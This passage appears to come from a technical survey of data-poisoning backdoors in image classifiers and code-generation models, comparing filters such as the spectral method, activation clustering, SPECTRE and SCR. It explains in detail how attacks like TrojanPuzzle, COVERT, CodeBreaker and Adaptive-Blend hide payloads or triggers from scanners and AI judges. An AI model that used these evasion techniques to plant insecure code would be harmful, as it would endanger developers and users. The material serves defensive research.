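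On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the model's internal representations separated poison from clean samples with almost 100% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. The filter made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews in which the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse". Words typical of each cluster helped to explain the result for the reviews. Among reviews labelled negative, the typical words of the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun".

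These tests all used a large share of poison, from 10% to 33%. Clustering has the same difficulty with rare poison as the spectral method. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. In the two-coordinate example, separating 5% poison reduces the variance by 4.75, compared with about 1.3 for cutting the clean samples in half. At 0.2% poison, separating it reduces the variance by only 0.2, so k-means cuts the clean samples in half instead.

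A defender can combine the two filters, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) does for medical images. One of its rules flags a sample only if the sample is in a suspicious cluster and has a spectral score in the top 10% of its class. Requiring both can reduce false alarms but cannot raise recall, because a sample that either filter misses gets no flag.

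### Correcting for the variation in clean data

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tries to make rare poison visible by removing the clean data's pattern of variation. It estimates how the clean vectors vary, then whitens the data, which means rescaling all the vectors so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example with 0.2% poison, whitening reduces the clean variance in the second coordinate from 2 to 1. The first coordinate, with a variance of 1.2, now varies most, and the poison is easy to see along it.

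The defender has to estimate the clean variation from data that contain poison. An ordinary estimate would include the poison's contribution, so scaling by it would remove that contribution too and leave a variance of 1 in both coordinates. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which limits the influence of a small group of unusual samples.

The estimator needs many samples, and 5,000 images per class are too few for vectors with 4,096 coordinates, so SPECTRE first keeps only the directions with the most variation. Keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable, but keeping too few may discard the direction that reveals the poison, so SPECTRE tries several settings and chooses the one with the highest average suspicion score. This score gives more weight to directions that still vary unusually after whitening, so it can detect poison spread over several directions.

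Hayase and colleagues compared the three filters on CIFAR-10 with a single altered pixel as the trigger. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images as there were poison images. The researchers gave the clustering filter extra help by specifying which cluster contained more poison.

| Poison images | Attack success without a filter | Removed by spectral method | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
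|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |

With 250 poison images, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time after filtering with the spectral method and retraining, but only 0.1% of the time after filtering with SPECTRE. With 125 poison images, the spectral method removed only clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining rose to 83%. Removing them barely changed the share of poison in the training data, so part of that rise may be variation between training runs.

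A strong backdoor also does not always leave a strong spectral signature. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, 500 poison images gave an attack success rate of 97.5%, but the spectral method removed only 19 of them, while SPECTRE removed 493. Even with a single-pixel trigger, the spectral method's results depended heavily on the classes involved. In nine further pairs of classes, it removed between 195 and 491 of the 500 poison images.

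Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE with parts left out, and the results support their explanation. For the attack that used 125 poison images with a single-pixel trigger, the filter found none of them without whitening, 51 with whitening based on an ordinary estimate, and 124 with whitening based on the robust estimate.

SPECTRE also performs poorly in some cases, mostly when the attacker splits the trigger among groups of samples. In one test with dogs and cats, each of three groups carried a different pixel, and the attacker used all three pixels together at test time. SPECTRE found one of the 125 poison images. The attack succeeded 67% of the time after retraining, compared with 53% without a filter. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in such cases the model merges the poison and clean vectors before the layer the filter examines. Attackers can also aim for this overlap directly, as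 Qi and colleagues did in their adaptive attacks, or use training images that never show the trigger.

### Settings for code models

In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) give three reasons why spectral and clustering filters may struggle with program code. Code has a nested structure that a single vector may not capture well. Programmers can write the same function in many ways, so a trigger may look like a normal difference in style. And a construction that is suspicious in one program may be reasonable in another.

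*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) describes poisoning a model that finds existing code for a code generator to use. Activation clustering, the spectral method and the token-based KillBadCode filter all failed to single out the poison.

Poor settings may explain some of the failures. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested the spectral method on models that write short summaries of Python functions. The payload was a fixed sentence about loading safely from disk. They tried three types of trigger, each at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

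For each of these nine scenarios, they tested 28 versions of the filter, or 252 combinations in all. The versions differed in the number of directions (1 to 50), the model that produced the vectors, and the share of the data removed (10% or 15%). Earlier work on code commonly used ten directions and removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The table shows the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, first with these usual settings and then with the best ones.

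| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same unused code in every sample | 0% → 0% | 98.25% → 28.07% | 100% → 42.11% |
| Unused code generated with some randomness | 0% → 0% | 100% → 4.29% | 100% → 99.02% |
| Changes fitted to the surrounding code | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 38.95% → 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual settings were suboptimal in six of the nine scenarios, but the alternative settings lowered the attack success rate in only five. The sixth appears to be the fitted trigger at 1%, where both settings stopped the attack and only the quality of the summaries differed.

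These are the best results from a search in which the researchers could check every version against the known trigger, which a real developer could not do. No version was best in every case, so the developer would also have to guess what kind of attack to prepare for.

The clearest pattern was that using more directions worked better when poison was rare. At 1% poison, the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the mathematics of the spectral method, because rare poison adds little variance and the direction that reveals it may be far down the list. At 5% and 10% poison, using fewer directions did slightly better on average, but the results varied too much to rely on this.

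More poison makes the right direction easier to find, but it also leaves more poisoned samples in the data at any given recall. Le and colleagues found that recall predicted the final attack success rate poorly. Its rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.311, where 1 means two measures rank all the results in the same order and 0 means no relation. The share of clean samples among those the filter kept correlated more strongly, at 0.761.

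That difference makes sense across poisoning rates, because recall does not account for how much poison there was to begin with. It is harder to explain at 5% poison alone, where the correlations were −0.045 and 0.569. When the poisoning rate and the number of removed samples are fixed, both measures should rank filters in the same order. Only the choice between removing 10% and 15% could change the order, and its effect should be small.

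The vectors also reflect ordinary properties of the code. The filter tended to miss poison in longer functions with more branches and loops when it used CodeBERT, one of the two models, and in shorter, simpler functions when it used CodeT5, the other.

Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a 1% poisoning rate. Increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the attack success rate for two triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The trigger that always inserted the same code still had a 100% success rate. Settings that work well for one model may therefore not work for another, even against a simple trigger.

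The trial training run also takes a lot of compute for larger language models. *GradSentry* (2026) avoids this run by examining output-layer gradients, the changes that each sample would make to that layer's parameters, before fine-tuning starts. Its premise is that clean samples mostly reinforce what the model has already learned, so their gradients concentrate in a few directions, while those of poison samples spread over more. Clean samples with content that is new to the model could weaken this distinction.

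### Poison without a trigger

All these filters have less to detect if the poison contains no trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested poison that pairs an ordinary description of a programming task with insecure code. The code performs the described task, and the description contains no trigger word. The attacker aims to make the model suggest insecure code when a user describes a similar task.

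Improta compared the spectral method, activation clustering and Semgrep on a training set of 1,200 samples, with poisoning rates from 5% to 20%. The first two methods used vectors from three code models. All three methods reached their highest F1 scores at the unrealistically high rate of 20%: 0.34 for the spectral method, 0.40 for clustering and 0.70 for Semgrep.

The spectral method's best result came from the model CodeT5+. Half of the samples it flagged were poison, but it found only a quarter of the 240 poison samples. It therefore flagged about 120 samples, so it could have found at most half of the poison even if every flagged sample had been poison. A larger removal limit might have improved recall, at the risk of removing more clean samples.

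The quality of the vectors also mattered. At 5% poison, the spectral method found 28% of the poison with CodeT5+ and 10% with CodeBERT. Removing the same number of samples at random would also find about 10%.

Semgrep did better because it examines the insecure code directly and does not need a trigger. At 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 poison samples but also flagged 80 clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.40. Its recall rose only from 58% at 5% poison to 62% at 20%. The F1 score was higher at 20% mainly because precision improved as poison became more common.

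All three methods raised false alarms on the dataset with no poison. Semgrep flagged 91 of the 1,200 samples, and the spectral method flagged about 10%. Clustering flagged from about 1% to 61%, depending on the code model and the clustering algorithm.

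## Payloads with a hidden or replaced part

Semgrep found more than half of Improta's poison because the insecure code was plainly visible in the training files. An attacker who expects such a check can move the payload to a part of the file that the tool skips, leave out part of the payload, or rewrite it. Aghakhani and colleagues tried the first two. Their main attack, TrojanPuzzle, can make a model suggest a payload that no poison sample contains in full.

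### Poison in comments

A program file contains text that the computer never runs, such as comments that explain the code and, in Python, docstrings that document a function. Code analysers usually skip this text, but a language model trains on the whole file and learns from comments and docstrings as it does from code.

COVERT, the simpler of the two attacks, exploits this difference. It takes poison files with openly insecure code and puts their entire contents inside docstrings. A payload on its own would mostly teach the model to write insecure code in docstrings. With the surrounding code included, the model learns which context leads to the payload and can produce it when a programmer is writing live code.

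An analyser that skips docstrings finds nothing to match in these files. A plain string search still finds every one, because the payload has moved but is still in the data verbatim.

A developer can also delete all comments and docstrings before training, as Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*. That would remove TrojanPuzzle's poison too, because it also sits in docstrings. But the model would lose ordinary-language explanations of what code does, and Aghakhani and colleagues cite earlier work on the value of comments for code models. A milder option would be to extract the commented text and run the analyser on any valid code in it. This should catch COVERT but would not catch TrojanPuzzle, whose payload is incomplete.

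### A word that no sample contains

A harmless example shows how a model can learn a payload from incomplete samples. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write "Paint the boat teal" and expects the developer to search the training data for that sentence. The attacker writes samples such as these:

- Today's colour is lemon. Paint the boat lemon.
- Today's colour is velvet. Paint the boat velvet.
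- Today's colour is Tuesday. Paint the boat Tuesday.

The words make little sense, but every sample ends by repeating the word that came after "colour is". If a user later writes "Today's colour is teal", supplying the word that the attacker left out, a model that has learned this pattern continues with "Paint the boat teal".

| Text | Search for "Paint the boat teal" | Search for "Paint the boat" |
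|---|---|---|
| Open poison: "Today's colour is teal. Paint the boat teal." | match | match |
| Poison with a replaced part: "Today's colour is lemon. Paint the boat lemon." | no match | match |
| The user's prompt: "Today's colour is teal." | no match | no match |
| The model's output: "Paint the boat teal." | match | match |

When part of the payload is replaced, the complete payload never appears in the training data, only in the trained model's output. A search of the data for "teal" would find only clean texts about colours.

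The variety of the words matters because it makes memorising a poor strategy. Training measures each prediction by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If *k* different words fill the gap equally often, a model that ignores the first sentence has an average loss of at least

ln *k*

With only one word, this minimum is zero, so the model can memorise "lemon" and never learn to copy. With 16 words, the minimum is about 2.8, while a model that copies can bring its loss close to zero. A model could also memorise 16 separate pairs, such as "lemon" with "lemon", which would not help with "teal". But a pretrained language model can already copy, so copying is probably easier to learn here than the 16 pairs.

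The samples must still have something in common for a model to learn one rule from them. They share the words around the two gaps, and within each sample the same word fills both gaps. A regular expression can describe this repetition. The pattern `colour is (\w+)\. Paint the boat \1` matches all three samples because `\1` stands for whatever word the brackets matched. But the developer would have to know the surrounding words to write this pattern, and a filter that counts single words cannot detect that the same word fills both gaps.

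TrojanPuzzle applies this idea to code. It leaves one gap in an import statement, a line near the top of a file that loads functions from a library, and another in the payload. In the published tests on web pages, the missing word was part of a function name that belongs in both places. Aghakhani and colleagues made several copies of each poison file and filled the two gaps in each copy with matching random text. When a programmer's file contains the normal import statement, the poisoned model can copy the missing word from it to complete the payload.

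### How attention copies a word

Modern language models are well suited to this task because they are built around attention, which carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An attention head at position *i* produces a vector *q*ᵢ, the query, and compares it with a vector *k*ⱼ, the key, at each position *j* up to that point. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the weight that position *j* receives is

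a(i, j) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

The denominator sums over all the positions compared, so the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted mixture of information from those positions. If nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head can pass on the word there. Training determines which kind of position gets the weight, but the word at that position can be one that never appeared there during training.

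The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes. If a text contains "Captain Orlov" and "Captain" appears again, an induction head makes "Orlov" more likely as the next word. It does the same in sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on the pair having appeared in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two attention steps. The first records the preceding token at each position. The second finds the position whose preceding token matches the current token and retrieves the token there.

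Induction heads are common even in small models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found them in all eight open models it examined, the smallest with 70 million parameters. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. A model of the size that Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned could therefore probably copy before it was trained on any poisoned data.

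Copying depends on other components as well as attention heads. In *Reading Without a Reader*, switching off the best induction head in the smallest model lowered a measure of the model's copying by 1.41, while switching off the other main component of the same layer, which processes each position separately, lowered it by 2.16. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

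Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words by their meaning. When they disabled the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Nonsense can only be copied token by token, so a model probably uses the token-copying heads to copy TrojanPuzzle's random filler. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses copying as its main example of a rule that a model can learn from one kind of data and apply to another. The attacker needs the model to do this when the missing word finally appears.

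However, an ordinary induction head would not solve the boat example, because it matches the word before the gap, which is "is" in the first sentence and "boat" in the second. The poison samples have to teach the model a new link between the two places. Aghakhani and colleagues say attention makes this possible. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because they report no measurements of the heads involved.

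### How often the attacks worked

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the attacks on CodeGen, a family of open code-writing models. They fine-tuned a version with 350 million parameters on 80,000 Python files, including 160 poison files, and tested it after each of three passes through the data. They ran separate trials for four vulnerabilities: web pages that can carry an intruder's script, file requests that can reach outside the permitted folder, unsafe loading of stored data, and database queries that an outsider can alter.

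For each vulnerability, the researchers took 40 real files that the model had not seen and cut each one off just before the security-relevant code. The model wrote 50 continuations of each file at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens. The attack counted as successful on a file if at least one of the first 10 or first 50 continuations contained the exact payload. The researchers report the best result across the three temperatures.

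The table shows averages over all four vulnerabilities and all three passes. "Open poison" means the insecure code was in the ordinary part of the file.

| Model and dataset | Suggestions counted | Open poison | COVERT | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| 350 million parameters, 80,000 files | 50 | 56.88% | 54.58% | 38.54% |
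| 350 million parameters, 160,000 files | 10 | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.00% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 80,000 files | 10 | 35.42% | 34.58% | 18.54% |

Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate. The difference between open poison and COVERT in the first row is 0.63 percentage points, or about one test file in 160. Leaving out part of the payload cut the success rate by about half within ten suggestions and by about a third within fifty. A model that gives more suggestions has more chances to put the right word in the gap.

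The poison had an effect even with TrojanPuzzle. Before fine-tuning, the 350-million-parameter model produced the payloads for an average of 3.75% of the files within ten suggestions and 5.6% within fifty. A model fine-tuned on clean files would have been a better comparison, because fine-tuning itself changes what a model suggests. The test also favored the attacker, because a programmer who sees one suggestion at a time would come across the payload at a lower rate.

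Doubling the number of clean files but keeping the same 160 poison files halved the poisoning rate to 0.1%, but TrojanPuzzle's success hardly changed. For the vulnerability involving file requests, increasing the dataset to 240,000 files lowered the rate to 0.067%, and TrojanPuzzle's best result within ten suggestions remained at 55%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poison samples matters more than their share of the data.

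Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, report an even lower poisoning rate for models that summarise code. Twenty poison samples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor, and the spectral method found none of them. Smaller training batches also helped the attacker. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, one model gave the payload for more than 30% of triggered inputs when it trained on one sample at a time, but for none when it trained on larger batches. The poison samples contained the complete payload, so the study supports the point that a few samples are enough but provides no evidence about payloads with hidden parts.

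TrojanPuzzle became less effective with more training. In the trial with file requests, its success rate within ten suggestions fell from 52.5% after two passes to 17.5% after ten, while the rate for open poison fell from 72.5% to 45%. Aghakhani and colleagues found this surprising, since image classifiers had tended to fit poison more closely as training continued. The same happened with the larger model, where TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 26.9% of the files after the first pass and 15.0% after the third.

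All the attacks were least effective with the web-page payload, which was also the rarest of the three payloads that the researchers counted in public code. They suggest that the poison had more to change because the model had been trained on so little similar code. A rare payload may therefore be harder for an attacker to teach, but a developer is also less likely to know about it.

TrojanPuzzle was less stable when the attack targeted one programmer, with the payload meant to appear only in files that had that author's name at the top. After the first pass, the three attacks succeeded within fifty suggestions on an average of 80.8% of these files. After the third pass, open poison succeeded on 75%, COVERT on 70%, and TrojanPuzzle on 45%.

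General tests of programming ability would not have exposed the poison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the small poisoned models solved an average of 14.6% within fifty attempts after three passes over the fine-tuning data, while a small model fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.7%. Among the larger models, the poisoned ones did better, solving 34.5% compared with 31.7% for the clean one.

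### What the attack depends on

A replaced part helps the attacker only if the missing word is in the user's prompt. Aghakhani and colleagues checked how often the word appeared in real files of the kind they targeted.

| Vulnerability | Relevant files | Files with the missing part in a usable place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web pages | 1,345 | 98.07% |
| Loading stored data | 862 | 91.88% |
| File requests | 88 | 87.50% |
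| Database queries | 249 | 37.35% |

The first three figures are high because programmers must import a library before using it, and the import statement often contains the same word as the payload. For database queries, the hidden part was punctuation, and most of the relevant files did not have it in a suitable place.

Some payloads share no word with their normal surroundings. For this reason, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) leaves TrojanPuzzle out of its tests for one of three vulnerabilities. Reviewers of the original TrojanPuzzle paper also objected that the attack does not work for arbitrary vulnerabilities, and that its limited success makes it less practical. Aghakhani and colleagues accepted both points in their published reply, but they expect stronger attacks to build on the same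 idea.

A model may sometimes fill the gap without copying the missing word from the trigger. Yan and colleagues gave six models poisoned with TrojanPuzzle the beginning of the payload without the trigger. Two models left the gap empty and produced broken code, as expected if they relied on copying. The other four completed the payload correctly, and Yan and colleagues suggest that these models had learned from ordinary code what belonged there.

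This makes the original results harder to explain. A piece missing from the poison samples may be common in the rest of the training data, and a model can fill it in from there instead of copying it from the user's prompt. The averages that Aghakhani and colleagues published do not separate correct copies from correct guesses. For a developer, the consequence is much the same, since a search for the complete payload finds no poison in either case. But a guess can be correct even when the missing word is not in the prompt, so the percentages in the table may understate how many files are at risk.

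The rest of the payload is still visible in the poison files. A developer who knows the payload can search for it with a pattern that allows any word in the gap, just as a search for "Paint the boat" finds every sample in the harmless example. This looser pattern may match more clean files, and the developer has to guess which parts the attacker left in. Near-duplicate removal can also detect the repeated copies.

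The attack defeats an exact signature, but Aghakhani and colleagues did not show that it defeats every kind of cleansing. They argue from the way the poison is built that it escapes the existing Semgrep rule. For filters that use internal representations, they cite Schuster and colleagues, who found that clustering and the spectral method flagged too many clean samples in the earlier attack, but they did not run either filter on their own poison. The earlier result gives developers little reason for confidence, and the small share of poison would make filtering harder, but how well these filters would do against TrojanPuzzle is unknown.

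### Tests on later models

*A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) repeated the attack on a CodeGen model with about 6 billion parameters, using nine prompts for each of the same four vulnerabilities. The poisoned model wrote insecure code for 19 of the 36 prompts, but the study gives no count for an unpoisoned model on those prompts. The poisoning may therefore not have caused some of the 19 cases, especially since CodeGen often wrote insecure code in the study's other tests.

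The study then trained the poisoned model further with several methods that adjust only a small number of values. The two most effective add trainable vectors to the model's input or layers, and each reduced the number of insecure answers from 19 to 7. They eliminated the web-page vulnerability in these tests, but the number of insecure answers for database queries rose from three to four.

Yan and colleagues used CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, which are newer models with about 7 billion parameters each. Poison made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, 5 to 25 times the share in the original experiment. They were testing CodeScan, a tool that inspects finished models, and they give no separate success rate for TrojanPuzzle. The models' ability to complete the payload in the test described above shows that the attack affected at least some of them, but not how often a programmer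 would receive the payload.

These results make it unlikely that the attack works only on the original small model. They provide no evidence that the latest models resist it, or that 160 poison files would affect them. A newer model could be more vulnerable if it is better at copying, or less vulnerable if it writes secure code more consistently.

### Equivalent code in place of the payload

TrojanPuzzle hides the complete payload only until the model writes it. Yan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a code analyser can then find it by checking the model's suggestions. Their attack, CodeBreaker, replaces the payload with different code that does the same thing. This disguised version appears in both the training data and the model's output. It is in the file's code, so deleting comments does not remove it. The prompt also does not have to supply a missing word.

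This is possible because programmers can usually achieve the same result in many ways. For example, a rule that looks for `2 + 2` will not match `8 / 2`, although both give 4. A better analyser can recognise some of these equivalences, but no tool can recognise all of them.

Yan and colleagues produced 50 disguised payloads for each of 15 vulnerabilities. They kept only payloads that passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, so every payload passed these tools wherever they had a rule for the vulnerability. SonarCloud and CodeQL were a fairer test because they were not used in the selection. Depending on the vulnerability, 94% to 100% of the payloads passed SonarCloud and 62% to 100% passed CodeQL, where the average was about 94%.

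Language models at the time were little better at detecting the payloads. When the researchers disguised the payloads further, GPT-3.5 missed them in 146 of 150 checks and GPT-4 in 129 of 150. The researchers also took 30 payloads disguised to get past GPT-4 and tested them on two models that had not been used to prepare them. Llama-3 missed 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25.

GPT-4 also flagged 33 of 40 harmless pieces of code that used two common programming techniques. With stricter instructions, it might have caught more of the disguised payloads, but a developer would then have had to discard even more clean code.

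Newer models are much better at recognising these disguises. In 2026, Yan and colleagues built a test set of 150 payloads disguised to evade code analysers and 150 disguised to evade GPT-4. They asked three models to look for any vulnerability, then repeated the test, this time naming the vulnerability to look for. The table shows the share of payloads each model caught.

| Model | Disguised against analysers, no hint | Disguised against analysers, vulnerability named | Disguised against GPT-4, no hint | Disguised against GPT-4, vulnerability named |
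|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

The columns without a hint are more realistic for cleansing, because a developer rarely knows which vulnerability the attacker has chosen. The test set contained only insecure code, so a judge that flagged every sample would have scored 100%. The results therefore measure recall, and the false-positive rate is unknown.

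The attack still worked when the payload was disguised. Following TrojanPuzzle's test design, Yan and colleagues tested the three versions of CodeBreaker with the web-page vulnerability and found that they succeeded on 38% to 41% of prompts within fifty suggestions. In another test, more than 97% of the disguised code that the model produced worked as intended for the two lighter versions. The share fell to 84.6% for the most elaborate version, partly because its payload was longer and the model sometimes stopped before the end.

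They also asked ten programmers to do two tasks with a code-writing model, one of which was poisoned. Nine accepted at least one of the two insecure suggestions. The study had no openly insecure suggestions for comparison, so it is better evidence that people check suggested code too little than that the disguise deceived them.

CodeBreaker's payload can escape rules written for known insecure code and still be repetitive. The poison samples for each version share the same disguised payload, and the experiment used 16 copies of each of ten files. Near-duplicate removal might therefore reduce the poison, and filters that combine evidence across samples could pick out unusual recurring tokens. Neither method would require the developer to recognise the code as insecure.

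An attacker could vary the payload to avoid this, but variation makes the payload harder for the model to learn. Yan and colleagues trained one CodeLlama model on three forms of the same payload, one undisguised and two disguised, all with the same trigger. Within five suggestions, the undisguised form appeared for eight test prompts, and each disguised form appeared for only two. The exact numbers mean little because the experiment used a single model, but the models in TrojanPuzzle's tests also learned less well when the poison samples differed.

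The advantage of newer judges may not last either. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to write a payload that GPT-5 did not detect. But attackers cannot adapt poison in this way once it is published. A developer who keeps the original training data can recheck it whenever a better judge becomes available, and retrain the model if the new judge finds poison the old one missed.

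## Triggers divided into pieces

An attacker can hide the trigger as well as the payload by splitting the trigger between training samples, parts of an input or contributors. But a model learns only from what is in the training samples, so splitting the trigger also changes which inputs later activate the backdoor.

### Partial triggers in different images

Qi and colleagues built two attacks on image classifiers to test the latent separability assumption, on which the spectral method, activation clustering and SPECTRE all depend. Adaptive-Blend starts from an older attack called Blend, whose trigger is a faint second picture laid over the whole image. They cut this picture into 16 squares and put a random half of them on each poison image, more faintly than usual. At test time they used the whole picture at its normal strength. Adaptive-Patch uses four small patches, with one on each poison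 image and two on each test image.

Both attacks also need cover samples, which here carry a partial trigger but keep their correct label. In the main Adaptive-Blend experiment, the CIFAR-10 training set contained 150 poison images and 150 cover images, with each group making up about 0.3% of the set. Adaptive-Patch used 150 poison images and 300 cover images.

With ordinary poison, the trigger overrides everything else in an image. Cover samples prevent this because a model that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify every one of them. The model has to base its predictions on both the trigger and the rest of the image, and its internal vectors come to reflect both.

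The whole trigger can still produce the attacker's label at test time because it is stronger than anything in the cover samples. Suppose each square adds one point to the score of the attacker's class, and an image's own content gives its true class between 6 and 10 points. Eight squares then give the attacker's label to some images but not others, as in the training data, while all 16 give it to every image. Real networks are more complicated. Qi and colleagues chose the cover samples at random, so the model also has to learn incidental details of individual images to fit their labels.

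Partial triggers can weaken the statistical signal too. If each square shifts an image's vector by a fixed amount, a random half of the squares produces, on average, half of the full shift. The variance that poison adds is proportional to the shift squared, so it falls to a quarter. But without cover samples, training can undo much of this reduction by strengthening the response to each square until half of them are enough to activate the backdoor.

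SPECTRE, which rescales the vectors to make rare poison stand out, removed 96.4% to 100% of the poison from six earlier attacks. After retraining, none of those attacks succeeded more than 7.7% of the time. The table compares Blend with the two new attacks.

| Attack | Success without a filter | Removed by spectral method | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
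| Blend | 89.0% | 53.8% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 13.3% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

Activation clustering removed nothing from either new attack, but it also removed nothing from Blend. Qi and colleagues trained models with and without random changes to the images, such as flips, and reported the better result for the filter, so a poor choice between the two does not explain the failures.

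SPECTRE removes samples only from the class that looks most suspicious. Against Adaptive-Patch, it used its whole removal quota on clean images, so it may have chosen the wrong class. When Qi and colleagues used the true poison labels to find the best dividing line between clean and poisoned vectors, the two groups still differed, though by much less than in the older attacks.

### How much of the hiding comes from splitting

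Further tests with Blend's trigger compare splitting the trigger with using cover samples. All four attacks in this table used 150 poison images. The partial triggers were also fainter than the whole one, so the table cannot separate the effect of splitting the trigger from the effect of fading it.

| Trigger in the poison images | Cover samples | Success without a filter | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after SPECTRE and retraining |
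|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole | no | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Partial | no | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| Whole | yes | 52.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Partial | yes | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

Cover samples did more than partial triggers to hide the poison from SPECTRE. They lowered the share of poison it removed by 60 to 68 percentage points, while partial triggers lowered it by 21 to 29. Cover samples also weakened the backdoor, but partial triggers restored much of its strength because the whole trigger used at test time was stronger than the partial ones in the cover samples.

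Without cover samples, splitting the trigger helped the attacker very little. SPECTRE missed about 49 of the 150 partially marked images, and those 49 produced an attack success rate of only 9.1%. Without a filter, 50 images with the whole trigger produced a rate of 69.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the images that escape a filter may be the most weakly marked, but it suggests that the model also learns less from a partial trigger.

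SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned samples when Qi and colleagues used the four patches of Adaptive-Patch without cover samples, and none when they included cover samples.

The number of cover samples also matters. With 150 poison images, adding 50 cover samples to Adaptive-Blend reduced SPECTRE's recall from 67.3% to 45.3%, and adding 200 reduced it to zero. Adding more than 200 only weakened the attack, whose success rate before any filtering fell to 56.5% with 450 cover samples.

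Cover samples also have to be chosen at random, so that the model can't learn a clear rule for when the trigger counts. TaCT, an older attack, takes all its poison from one class and its cover samples from a few others, so the model can learn that the trigger counts only on images of the first class. SPECTRE removed at least 90% of TaCT's poison even when Qi and colleagues used the four different patches in the attack.

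The attacker also has to choose the right amount of poison. Adaptive-Blend succeeded 18.1% of the time with 50 poison images and 58.2% with 100. With 1,000, the poison images became much easier to filter out, even though the number of cover samples grew in proportion. Qi and colleagues explain that so many marked images make the trigger stand out statistically, and the model learns a strong response to it despite the cover samples.

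Results on other data and networks were less clear. On a traffic-sign dataset, SPECTRE found none of the poison from the two new attacks, but it also missed all the poison from three older ones, including Blend. On VGG-16, a different type of network, the plain spectral method removed more than half of the poison from both new attacks, while SPECTRE again removed none.

### Newer filters against the same attacks

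Later work confirms that the older filters have trouble with these attacks, but several newer ones do much better. *SCR* is the most recent. Its method, by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assumes that the developer has 30 clean samples per class. For each suspect image, it looks for the mixture of clean vectors from the same class that comes closest to the image's vector *h*, and keeps what is left over:

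*r* = *h* − Σⱼ αⱼ*h*ⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

Here *h*ⱼ is the vector of clean sample *j* and αⱼ is its weight in the mixture. A large remainder *r* may just mean that the image is unusual, so the method looks for a direction that many remainders in a class share and removes the samples that lie far along it.

This method subtracts normal variation image by image, whereas SPECTRE corrects for it across a whole class. Against Adaptive-Blend, it found at least 98% of the poisoned samples with a false-positive rate of 0.30%. Across all twelve attacks in the study, retraining on the filtered data brought the average attack success rate below 1%.

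However, Yang and colleagues typically poisoned 1% or 5% of the training set, which is 500 or 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Adaptive-Blend is hardest to detect with far fewer poisoned images, so their result may not hold for 150. The method also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, because it looks for a class whose shared shift stands out from the others.

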